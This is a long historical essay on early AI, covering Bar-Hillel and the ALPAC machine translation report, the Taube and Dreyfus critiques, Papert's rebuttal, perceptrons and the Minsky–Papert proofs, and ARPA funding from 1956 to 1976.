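Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. His claim that no machine could have enough of it was much weaker, because it assumed that somebody would have to write the facts down. Neural networks have since made his conclusion obsolete. They learn enough about pens and boxes from their training to choose the right meaning of "pen", and in 2026 they translate most ordinary prose well without a human editor.

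Bar-Hillel wanted the work to continue. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the longer article to which the "Demonstration" is an appendix, he thought that commercial translation done partly by machine was attainable in the near future. Nobody was even planning a centre for such work, and he blamed this on the pursuit of full automation, which he called "just a dream" (quoted in Asia Times, 2020).

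### What ALPAC was asked and what it found

In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting also for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise the three agencies on machine translation. The committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait for his bets to come true. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard; the linguist Eric Hamp of Chicago; David Hays of RAND; and Alan Perlis of Carnegie, who designed programming languages. A seventh member, the linguist Charles Hockett, resigned before the committee wrote its report.

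Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation, so the committee had experience of the subject, but none of its members was an enthusiast. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

The members reasoned that an agency could support such research either because it was good science relevant to the agency's mission or because it promised to save money, improve performance or meet an operational need soon. They concluded that the agencies had mostly paid for practical results, so they judged the work by that standard.

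ALPAC first asked whether the government needed more translation, and found that it didn't. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. Some 500 translators were registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent work to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. No intelligence organisation had asked for more money for human translators. Several studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

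ALPAC took most of its cost figures from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little's study of the Air Force system. The quality ratings were the committee's own.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Good |
| Machine, with human editing | $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine, unedited | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

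The figure for edited machine translation leaves out overheads and the cost of equipment, so the true cost was higher. The Air Force system was also slow. A document spent an average of 109 days in it, mostly waiting for editors and for people to assemble the pages, while JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. ALPAC had 23 translators translate one Russian text and edit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, though editing slowed down the fastest translators and sped up the slowest.

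To measure quality, Carroll had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate sentences from six translations of a Soviet book about machines and thought. On a scale from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), the three human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the three machine translations averaged 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant readers could get the general idea only after considerable study.

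Samples in the report show the kinds of errors the students faced. The Air Force system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. A Georgetown system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". A more famous example is apocryphal. In it, a computer translates "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produces "the vodka is good but the meat is rotten". Hutchins (1995), in *"The whisky was invisible", or Persistent myths of MT*, notes that people also tell the story with whisky or steak, and about German, Japanese or Chinese. In any case, American projects mainly translated from Russian, not into it.

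Unedited output was cheap, but ALPAC argued that its readers paid for the saving with their time. Carroll's readers had needed about twice as long for it, or roughly five extra minutes per 1,000 words. At $10 an hour for a reader's time, that came to 80 cents each:

saving per 1,000 words = $21.60 − $7.63 − ($0.80 × number of readers)

The saving turns into a loss at the 18th reader, and one agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation. This is one of the report's weaker arguments. ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, although it complained elsewhere about translations that nobody read. Another study it quoted found that people were only 21% slower with unedited output, which would move the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. But the same study found that their comprehension of physics texts was 29% lower than with a human translation, and the formula doesn't account for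 misunderstandings.

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" that machine translation would become useful. It recommended funding two areas instead, one of them computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. It said the agencies should support this work as a science, without expecting better translations from it. In a separate statement, Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres. The academy had requested the statement because it feared that the report alone would end support for linguistics too.

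The other area was practical help for human translators. In a small experiment, the West German armed forces had given translators a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in each text. Without it, translators took 66% longer on average and made about 50% more errors.

### What happened after the report

Some of the money had gone before the academy's first printing of the report, dated November 1966. ALPAC's list shows that Air Force spending fell from just over $2 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, and that the CIA's direct grants to Georgetown ran only to March 1963. The report therefore seems to have confirmed a decline in funding that had already begun. Nelson (1967), writing in the journal *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions with translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA itself, and wrote that "the bloom is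 now off the rose". Wayne State University in Detroit also continued its work, according to the translation company Pangeanic. In 1968 the researchers' professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name and kept "computational linguistics".

The Air Force kept using machine translation despite ALPAC's advice, and in 1970 it replaced its system with Systran, which a former Georgetown researcher, Peter Toma, had developed. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976. Research also continued abroad, notably in Grenoble, France, and in Montreal, where a group built a program that began translating Canadian weather forecasts in 1977.

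These customers are evidence for the main criticism in Hutchins (1996), a review of the report thirty years on. Hutchins argues that ALPAC was too narrow, because it considered the needs of American government agencies and scientists and ignored those of commerce and industry. ALPAC itself observed that English-speaking scientists needed translation less than any others, since 76% of the papers in a survey of *Physics Abstracts* were in English. A country with two official languages, or an organisation with four, would have weighed the costs and benefits differently.

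Hutchins also objects that ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 system beside the much worse output of 1964, as if the field had gone backwards. The earlier system translated only sentences chosen for it. The criticism is fair, though ALPAC did describe the old examples as "simple, or selected, text" and called such results deceptively encouraging.

The case for the report is still strong. The agencies had asked about their own needs, and human translation met those needs faster, better and more cheaply. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told Pierce that machine translation served "no useful purpose without postediting" and was probably uneconomical with it. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but said nobody knew when. ALPAC was also right about computer aids, which eventually became standard in the profession, as Long recounts in a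 study of translators and their machines. Other people made the main mistake by treating findings about translating Russian journals for agencies in Washington as a verdict on machine translation everywhere.

This had little effect on the AI laboratories. ARPA, which is not on ALPAC's list of sponsors, was giving them more money than they had ever had.

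## Arguments that the methods would not extend, 1960–1972

While ARPA paid for more programs like those in "Computers and Thought", a few critics argued that methods that worked on small problems would fail on larger ones. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, made this argument against symbolic AI. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert made it against neural networks and were the only ones of the four with mathematical proofs.

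### Taube's demand for evidence

Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley, knew the computing business from the inside. He had developed coordinate indexing, which finds documents by combining subject terms and was a forerunner of modern search systems. Taube (1961), in *Computers and Common Sense*, examined the evidence that machines could, or ever would, translate languages, learn as people do and make decisions. The subtitle, *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, reflects his conclusion. *Machine Translation*, a review of the book in a library journal, began by noting that this "slender book" of 136 pages took on many weighty subjects, including the meaning of meaning.

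Taube complained mainly that researchers presented hopes as results. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) quotes his warning that science turns into superstition when scientists accept explanations "merely on the basis that they could be true". He cited alchemy and phrenology to show that a field can be popular and academically respectable without being sound. He worried that the researchers' promises would draw public money away from better uses.

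Taube most often criticised the General Problem Solver. According to Bardi, he objected that its abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with the way people solve problems, which depends on context. He was right to question whether the program was "general", since people had to write a new table for it for every subject.

Armer had already given the usual reply to sceptics, that nobody had shown intelligent machines to be impossible. That doesn't answer Taube, who was asking for evidence that the existing methods would produce such machines. But the lack of evidence in 1961 was a good reason to withhold belief, and perhaps money, not to call the whole idea a myth, as Taube did. Machines now translate languages and learn from examples, whether or not they learn in the same sense as people.

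Taube expected critics of science to be "pilloried and what is worse, disregarded", and he was right about being disregarded. Garvey (2021), in *The “General Problem Solver” Does Not Exist*, writes that Taube's book has been mostly forgotten. Garvey argues that it deserves better, because Taube was an insider who criticised AI on behalf of the public and because much of his criticism still applies. The article's title is literally false, since Newell and Simon did run a program of that name, but it is true in the sense that no program of the time could solve problems in general.

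### Dreyfus on early success and later stagnation

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart as a consultant to evaluate its AI research. Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and then turned it into a paper. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers with alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. RAND printed the paper with a note that the views were his own. Newell and Simon, whose work he had singled out, criticised the paper vigorously.

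Dreyfus saw a recurrent pattern in the field, "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and translation fitted it best. In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board in 1956, and two years later Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program that they had not finished debugging. Philosophers and scientists were soon repeating that machines played a good game. In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", two years before Simon's deadline for a computer to become world champion. Pattern recognition, another of Dreyfus's four areas, was an exception, since he admitted that it had never had any easy early successes.

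Dreyfus was at his best when he checked other people's enthusiastic claims. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, reviewing "Computers and Thought", had praised Gelernter's geometry program for a new proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof shows that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. It compares the triangle with its mirror image and concludes that the angles must match because the sides do. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had published the same proof around the year 300.

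Dreyfus also attacked the idea of a continuum of intelligence, which Feigenbaum and Feldman had taken from Armer. They defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

To explain why programs got stuck, Dreyfus looked at how people think. He quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud, began "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" and only then worked through particular moves. Dreyfus called the two stages zeroing in and counting out. Simon believed that good players find promising moves by a fast unconscious search with heuristics. Dreyfus asked why the player would then switch to a slow, clumsy conscious search rather than let the unconscious one run on to the best move. He believed players are dimly aware of the whole board, as people hear a clock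 without noticing it until it stops. He called this fringe consciousness. He thought people can also tell essential features from accidental ones and can tolerate ambiguity, settling what a word means only as precisely as the situation requires.

Dreyfus argued that researchers overlooked all this because they took for granted that thinking consists of simple, definite steps like those of a computer, which he called the associationist assumption. Newell and Simon's evidence for it was the match between GPS and the student who solved logic problems aloud, but they listed five exceptions. In one, the student realised that he should have applied an earlier rule to only one side of the expression, and went back to correct it. Nothing in GPS corresponded to this. Dreyfus compared their confidence to that of a Galileo who announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

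His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) divided the assumption into four:

- **Biological:** the brain works with something like on-off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** people can state all knowledge as formal rules, whether or not the mind follows them.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others.

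The last two matter most for engineering. A programmer can ignore how the brain works, but can't write down a program's knowledge unless it comes in pieces that fit into rules. Dreyfus had illustrated the difficulty in 1965 with a bet on a horse race. A program can use the horses' past performance, but the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list every such possibility beforehand.

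### Papert's reply and a game of chess

The fullest reply came from Papert, a South African mathematician who had studied children's learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget before joining MIT in 1963. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a three-chapter draft memo, Papert (1968) called Dreyfus's work irresponsible and his facts "almost always wrong". He was particularly angry about the suggestion that Simon had misled people, since Dreyfus had taken many of the difficulties he described from Simon and Newell's own papers.

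Much of the memo is abuse, but Papert had serious objections. He argued that Dreyfus compared machines with an impossibly good human. A program that ignores the goldenrod will sometimes lose its bet, but so will nearly every human bettor. He also argued that the way a task feels to a person doesn't determine how a machine has to do it. Even if chess masters do zero in on a weak rook through fringe consciousness, a program may find the same rook by checking all the pieces in turn.

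Papert's strongest objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had put checkers among the activities that a computer can handle by calculation and chess among those that it mostly can't. Papert suggested that a position offers about 7 legal moves in checkers and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means considering:

7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in checkers

30⁶ = 729,000,000 sequences in chess

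The gap between chess and checkers is large, but it is a difference of degree. A computer able to examine 729 million sequences would see six moves ahead in chess and ten in checkers, and faster machines would keep improving play in both. Dreyfus had also claimed that a program could explore all the possibilities in checkers twenty moves ahead. At 7 moves a position, that makes about 80 million billion sequences, which would have taken an IBM 7094 some 10,000 years if it examined each one in the time of a single addition. Samuel's program could look far ahead because it did so only along selected lines. Dreyfus also repeated the false story that the program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, so he thought checkers was closer to solved than it was.

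Papert complained that Dreyfus, in arguing that AI had stagnated, cited almost nothing except old papers reprinted in anthologies and had no measure of progress. He compared AI with aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on narrow technical problems. An onlooker who expected each engineer to produce an aeroplane would think the field had stopped. This may well be right about a healthy field, but an unhealthy one also produces technical papers. Papert offered improving performance as evidence of progress, and his main example was a chess program.

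Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, had written a chess program called MacHack that was good enough to enter tournaments. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it in 1967, and the program beat him soundly. An AI newsletter printed the game under his remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but he had also written that "the boundary is near", and that optimism about crossing it bordered on self-delusion. Papert pointed out that either tournament chess lay inside the boundary, in which case the boundary was not near, or it lay outside, in which case Dreyfus's way of locating boundaries didn't work.

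### Which of Dreyfus's claims have lasted

Dreyfus was unusually specific about what digital computers could and could not do, so it is possible to compare his classification with the record.

| Kind of activity | Examples Dreyfus gave | What he expected of digital computers | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorising syllables, word-by-word translation | Success | Success by the early 1960s |
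| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, simple logic | Success | Success; a full solution of checkers in 2007 |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Very limited success | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and go in 2016; AI proved major theorems in 2026 |
| Everyday, informal activity | Riddles, translation that depends on understanding, recognising varied and distorted patterns | No success | Neural networks do all of these |

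The two lower rows contradict him. He could not defend his position by replying that neural networks are a different kind of machine, because neural networks run on digital computers. In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, he wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". In his 1965 paper, he expected that significant progress in both areas would require an entirely new kind of hardware, for which the only prototype was the brain.

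His claims about rules have lasted much better. He thought that nobody would get a machine to understand ordinary language or recognise a face by writing down enough facts and heuristics, and nobody has. The systems that succeeded learned from examples, and even their makers have trouble reading what they learned. His account of chess has also aged well. In AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, a neural network takes in the whole position and picks out a few promising moves, and a search then works through them, which is close to the zeroing in and counting out he described.

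In a later essay, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described AI as divided into two schools from the start. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model and used statistics. If Hubert Dreyfus had confined his 1965 argument to the logic school, most of it would still stand.

### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's perceptron belonged to the learning school. The Mark I, the version his group built at Cornell, had an artificial retina of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 square. Wires connected the sensors, largely at random, to 512 association units, each of which could receive signals from up to 40 sensors. The association units sent signals to eight output units. Only the weights on the connections to the output units could change, and electric motors set them by turning dials.

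Like the two-key alarm, an output unit fires (gives the answer 1) if its weighted sum exceeds its threshold, and otherwise gives 0. The learning rule changes nothing after a right answer. After a wrong one, it makes a small correction, here with a step size of 0.25:

```
new weight    = old weight    + 0.25 × (right answer − given answer) × input
new threshold = old threshold − 0.25 × (right answer − given answer)
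```

Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire if at least one of them is on. Its weights are 0.2 and 0.6, and its threshold is 0.5. With only the first input on, the sum is 0.2, so the unit gives 0 when it should give 1. The error is 1, so the first weight rises by 0.25 to 0.45, and the threshold drops by the same amount to 0.25. The second weight stays at 0.6 because its input was off. After this one correction, the unit fires when either or both inputs are on and doesn't fire when both are off.

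Rosenblatt's group proved that if any setting of a perceptron's weights and threshold performs a task, the learning rule will find one that does after a finite number of corrections. The theorem is strong, and Minsky later said he had not believed it at first. But it does not apply to tasks that no setting can perform.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest such task is called exclusive-or. Think of a lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end, which is lit when exactly one of the switches is up. A single unit would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ that meet four requirements:

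| First input | Second input | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first requirement is that θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the fourth requirement is that w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No numbers can satisfy all four requirements, so training cannot succeed.

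A second unit solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives the original inputs with weights of 1, and its threshold is 0.5. If only one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1 and it fires. If both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire. People now call an intermediate unit like this a hidden unit.

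The limits of single-layer networks were already known before 1969. The engineer J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to explain them in 1961, as Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. Hawkins's article appeared in the same volume of the radio engineers' journal as Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence".

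In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines with one layer of adjustable weights, like the Mark I, and asked how much of the retina an association unit must take input from for the machine to do a given task. They wanted each unit to take input from only a few points, since the appeal of a perceptron was that many simple local observations might add up to a judgement about the whole picture.

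Their best-known results are about two tasks, parity and connectedness. The parity task is to tell whether the number of lit points on the retina is odd or even, and exclusive-or is the same task with two points. They proved that parity requires at least one association unit to receive signals from every point on the retina. On the Mark I, that would have meant 400 connections to a unit that could take 40. The connectedness task is to tell whether the lit points form one connected figure or several separate ones. For this task, the number of points from which a unit must receive signals grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need signals from many hundreds of points each.

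These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks with more adjustable layers. As shown above, two units can compute the exclusive-or of a pair of points. A network can combine the 400 points in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and after about nine rounds it has the parity of the whole retina, although no unit has more than three inputs. Minsky and Papert knew that several layers could compute such things, but they discussed the extension to more layers only briefly. Their view that it would prove "sterile" was an intuitive judgement, not a theorem.

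In the journal *Science*, Newell called *Perceptrons* a great book. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block thought the title seriously misleading, because Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons so narrowly. Both opinions are defensible, since the book contains excellent mathematics about a class of machine that neural network researchers already wanted to leave behind.

### Whether the book killed neural network research

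The popular story is that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* destroyed a thriving field. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and wrote that they had partly wanted to stop funding and effort from going into misleading practical applications of networks. He also said that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do, and that readers had taken it to prove far more than it did.

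The dates are the main problem with the popular version. Two of the three American projects that Olazaran follows gave up on neural networks three or four years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had a network machine called Madaline and looked for ways to train two layers at once. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 the group was switching to adaptive antennas, which cancel interference, and a single trainable unit worked very well for that purpose. Engineers later used the same learning method in telephone modems.

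The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had a machine called Minos. Charles Rosen, who led the work, recalled that research money was running out and that each small advance was getting harder. He said of training more than one layer that "we never solved that problem" and that everybody was aware of it. Around 1966 the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it the programming language LISP, and turned to symbolic AI. Its next project was the robot Shakey. Rosen needed a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

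Rosenblatt carried on, but he had never had money on ARPA's scale. By September 1961 the US Navy's research office had awarded his group further contracts worth $153,000, shortly before ARPA began spending millions on its favoured laboratories. He was also more candid about his machine than the press claims of 1958 suggest. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently. The two he called most baffling were separating a figure from its background, which is close to Minsky and Papert's connectedness task, and forming abstract concepts. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

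*Perceptrons* came too late to cause the decline in neural network research, although Minsky's arguments may have contributed to it. He had been making them since the late 1950s, often in public debates with Rosenblatt, and had advised the SRI group a couple of times. He and Papert began the book in about 1963 and spent years on the proofs.

Minsky and Papert's book probably had more effect after 1969. According to 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, people who presented work on multilayer networks were asked for almost 25 years whether they had read it. The same account suggests that engineers were glad of an excuse to avoid a complicated subject when they had good alternatives.

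Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the proofs did not settle the matter by themselves. In his view, people came to read them as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI had by then become the established approach, with its own authorities and control over resources. This explains well why people treated a theorem about one layer as if it applied to all networks, but less well why Widrow left. He had an incentive to stay and a method that worked for one layer, and he gave up because he couldn't find one for two layers.

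The difficulty in training networks with hidden units was a form of the credit-assignment problem that Minsky had described in 1961. When such a network gives a wrong answer, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done, but not what each hidden unit should have done. Adjusting the weights slightly to see what happens doesn't help much either, because a threshold unit either fires or does not, and a small change in one weight usually leaves the answer the same.

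Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve. A slight change in any weight then changes the output slightly, so a program can work backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and which way to move it. Several people had worked out versions of the method before it became widely known in 1986. In one early demonstration, a small network learned exclusive-or. Papert noted that the network needed 2,232 rounds of training, and in 1988 he still thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated.

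Twenty years earlier, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for judging all digital computers by "the puny machines of the first decade". The neural networks of the 1960s and 1980s were also puny. The Open University lists image recognition, speech recognition and translation among the current uses of the perceptron's descendants, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks with many layers.

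## American military funding, 1956–1976

The symbolic programs that won out over Rosenblatt's networks also depended on military money, though there was little of it at first. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force paid through RAND for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist and for the JOHNNIAC computer that ran it. Simon, Newell and their students at Carnegie relied mainly on the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) until the early 1960s.

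MIT's AI group began in 1957 with a verbal agreement. Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory there, gave McCarthy and Minsky "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In exchange, they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics students the laboratory had promised to support.

IBM was the obvious alternative to the armed forces as a source of funding. It employed Samuel and Gelernter and had sent researchers to Dartmouth. But an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company became less interested in the field.

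### Licklider's office and its laboratories

The Defense Department created ARPA in 1958 as its space agency in response to Sputnik. ARPA lost that job almost immediately to NASA, the new civilian agency, and turned to missile defence and other research. In 1961 President Kennedy asked for better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. The next year ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, set up the Information Processing Techniques Office to work on the underlying problems in computing. Licklider took charge of the office in October 1962. Ruina spent most of his time on missile defence and largely left him alone.

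People often sum up Licklider's approach as funding "people, not projects". According to the National Research Council, ARPA, unlike the National Science Foundation, did not send applications to outside experts for review. A programme manager with an idea had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Contracts ran for several years, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their doctorates. ARPA also had no duty to spread its money around the country. ONR often gave a researcher a small contract first, and ARPA then funded the promising work on a larger scale.

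The "people" ARPA's computing office funded were a few laboratory heads and their teams. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, could not remember it ever funding one individual's work. The heads of the office came from the same small circle and could choose their own successors. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and MIT received a large share of the funding he awarded. According to Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003), Licklider directed MIT's ARPA-funded Project MAC from 1967 to 1970, then ran the ARPA office again in 1974 and 1975. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, finds this "a little too cozy by modern standards" but calls the early results spectacular, since the office fostered time-sharing, computer graphics and the network that grew into the internet.

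Project MAC, which began in 1963, was mainly an effort to let many people use one computer at once. It had received $25 million by 1970. The National Research Council reports that about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000 a year, went to AI, with few specific objectives. Another chapter of the Council's report says that MIT's AI laboratory got $1 million through the project, which can hardly be the total for all seven years if the annual figure is right.

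ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office made Stanford its third main centre after McCarthy moved there. In 1965 it raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. The National Research Council gives no totals for Stanford or Carnegie, but Moravec later spoke of contracts worth two million dollars a year. SRI, which built Shakey, became the fourth centre in 1966. Nine other universities formed a second tier. Newell said nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

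Licklider justified AI to the Defense Department as a key to advanced command and control. For the first ten to fifteen years, though, researchers could treat their work as having no immediate application. They liked this, but it meant few officers or officials outside ARPA had any reason to care whether the work continued.

### AI beside other military computing

Licklider estimated that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research by 1975. An outline for a research plan from that spring gave a lower figure, over $35 million. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of SAGE, a network of radars and computers that the Air Force built to detect Soviet bombers.

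| Programme | Cost |
|---|---|
| SAGE air defence network, completed in 1963 | $8 billion to $12 billion |
| IBM's earnings from 56 computers for SAGE | over $500 million |
| ARPA's basic AI research to 1975 | over $50 million |
| Machine translation research to 1965, all agencies | $19.8 million |
| Whirlwind, the MIT computer on which SAGE was based | $17.4 million |

SAGE cost at least 160 times as much as a decade of ARPA's AI research, and it was out of date when it was completed because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

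The sums were large for the field, however. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, and the 1975 outline includes a guess that the agency provided about 75% of the field's support. The outline's author thought this reliance on one agency was unsound. An official who approved far larger weapons projects could change the direction of American AI without much effect on the defence budget.

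### What Congress changed in 1969

During the Vietnam War, students and politicians began to object to the military's role in universities. Protests at MIT drove researchers in Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades. Minsky reportedly thought that Defense Department money corrupted research less than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have.

The Mansfield Amendment, a section of the defence authorisation act of 19 November 1969, forbade the Defense Department to fund any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It applied to the whole department, not just ARPA. The strict wording lasted for a single budget year, because the next act, of October 1970, required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether a project had one.

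Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, instead describes a 1973 law that prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, and links it to the agency's change of name. But the National Research Council dates the restriction to 1969 and the new name, DARPA, to 1972. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, also has the new name in use from 1972. Haigh's date is probably a mistake, because a 1973 law cannot explain a 1972 renaming and the restriction Haigh describes closely resembles the 1969 one. The new name was not used consistently. George Heilmeier, who became director a few years later, recalled that the agency was sometimes ARPA and sometimes DARPA, depending on the audience.

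The amendment continued to affect research after its wording had lapsed. Some programme managers expected that rewriting their project descriptions would be enough, and often it was. But Congress had given a clear signal, and agencies began to want results sooner. Several of the Defense Department's basic research programmes in computing moved to the National Science Foundation. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. AI had been easy to overlook inside larger projects, but now its researchers had to write interim reports and show tangible results.

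### What happened to the budgets

Nobody seems to have published year-by-year figures for ARPA's spending on AI. Most available figures cover either all of its computing research or one part of its AI research.

| Year | Available figure |
|---|---|
| 1962 | $9 million for the whole computing office |
| 1965 | $15 million for the whole computing office |
| 1970 | $23 million for the whole computing office |
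| 1971–1976 | $3 million a year for speech understanding |
| 1975 | Defense Department funding for all mathematics and computer science at its lowest in two decades |
| 1976 | AI budget planned at the same level as 1975, but with applied work added |

The office's budget rose throughout the 1960s. In the early 1970s more than half of it went to what the Pentagon called exploratory development, as opposed to basic research, and this category accounted for most of the growth after 1971. Much of the money went to a computer network and an experimental supercomputer, so AI researchers could face tighter budgets even while the office's total budget grew.

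The National Research Council concludes that the flow of AI money to Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" after Roberts took over, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse. Funding did reach a low point in 1975, but that low point covered mathematics and all of computing, so it cannot mainly reflect a judgment about AI.

### Heilmeier and the Easter message

Heilmeier took over DARPA around the end of 1974. He was an electrical engineer who had developed liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA and then worked on research policy at the Pentagon. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, the move away from basic research had begun under his predecessor, Stephen Lukasik. Heilmeier pushed it much harder.

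The best evidence of what this meant for AI is *Easter Message* (Licklider, 1975), a long message sent to the heads of the main laboratories over the new computer network. Licklider warned them of an accelerating tendency at the top of DARPA to devalue basic research. He thought it obvious that computers able to understand speech and ordinary language would matter to the armed forces, but Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed them and would help pay for them now. Officials asked what the department had got for its $50 million, and most people who tried to answer said they did not know, or even "nothing". Licklider could point to time-sharing, programming techniques and DENDRAL, the chemistry program, but the officials were really asking "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

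George Heilmeier's list of useful tasks included reading Morse code through noise, picking out key words in speech, and helping interpret sonar. After one round of meetings, a colleague told Licklider, "I think we are slowly holding our own with George".

Licklider finished the message a few days later, with more definite news. DARPA would no longer fund AI as open-ended research. It wanted to redirect most of the work to tests on real military problems and have other agencies take over more of the basic research. During this change, some contracts would be extended only briefly, perhaps by six months. Licklider also reported that the overall AI budget would not fall for the time being. But basic research still faced a substantial cut in real terms, because the same sum now had to cover applications as well, and American prices rose by about 9% in 1975.

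In August 1975 the office told McCarthy that his Stanford laboratory's proposal asked for considerably more money than was available. The research closest to McCarthy's interests was formal reasoning, the study of how to express and check arguments in logic. DARPA's headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on it because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems. The office was much happier with the laboratory's revised plans for computer vision.

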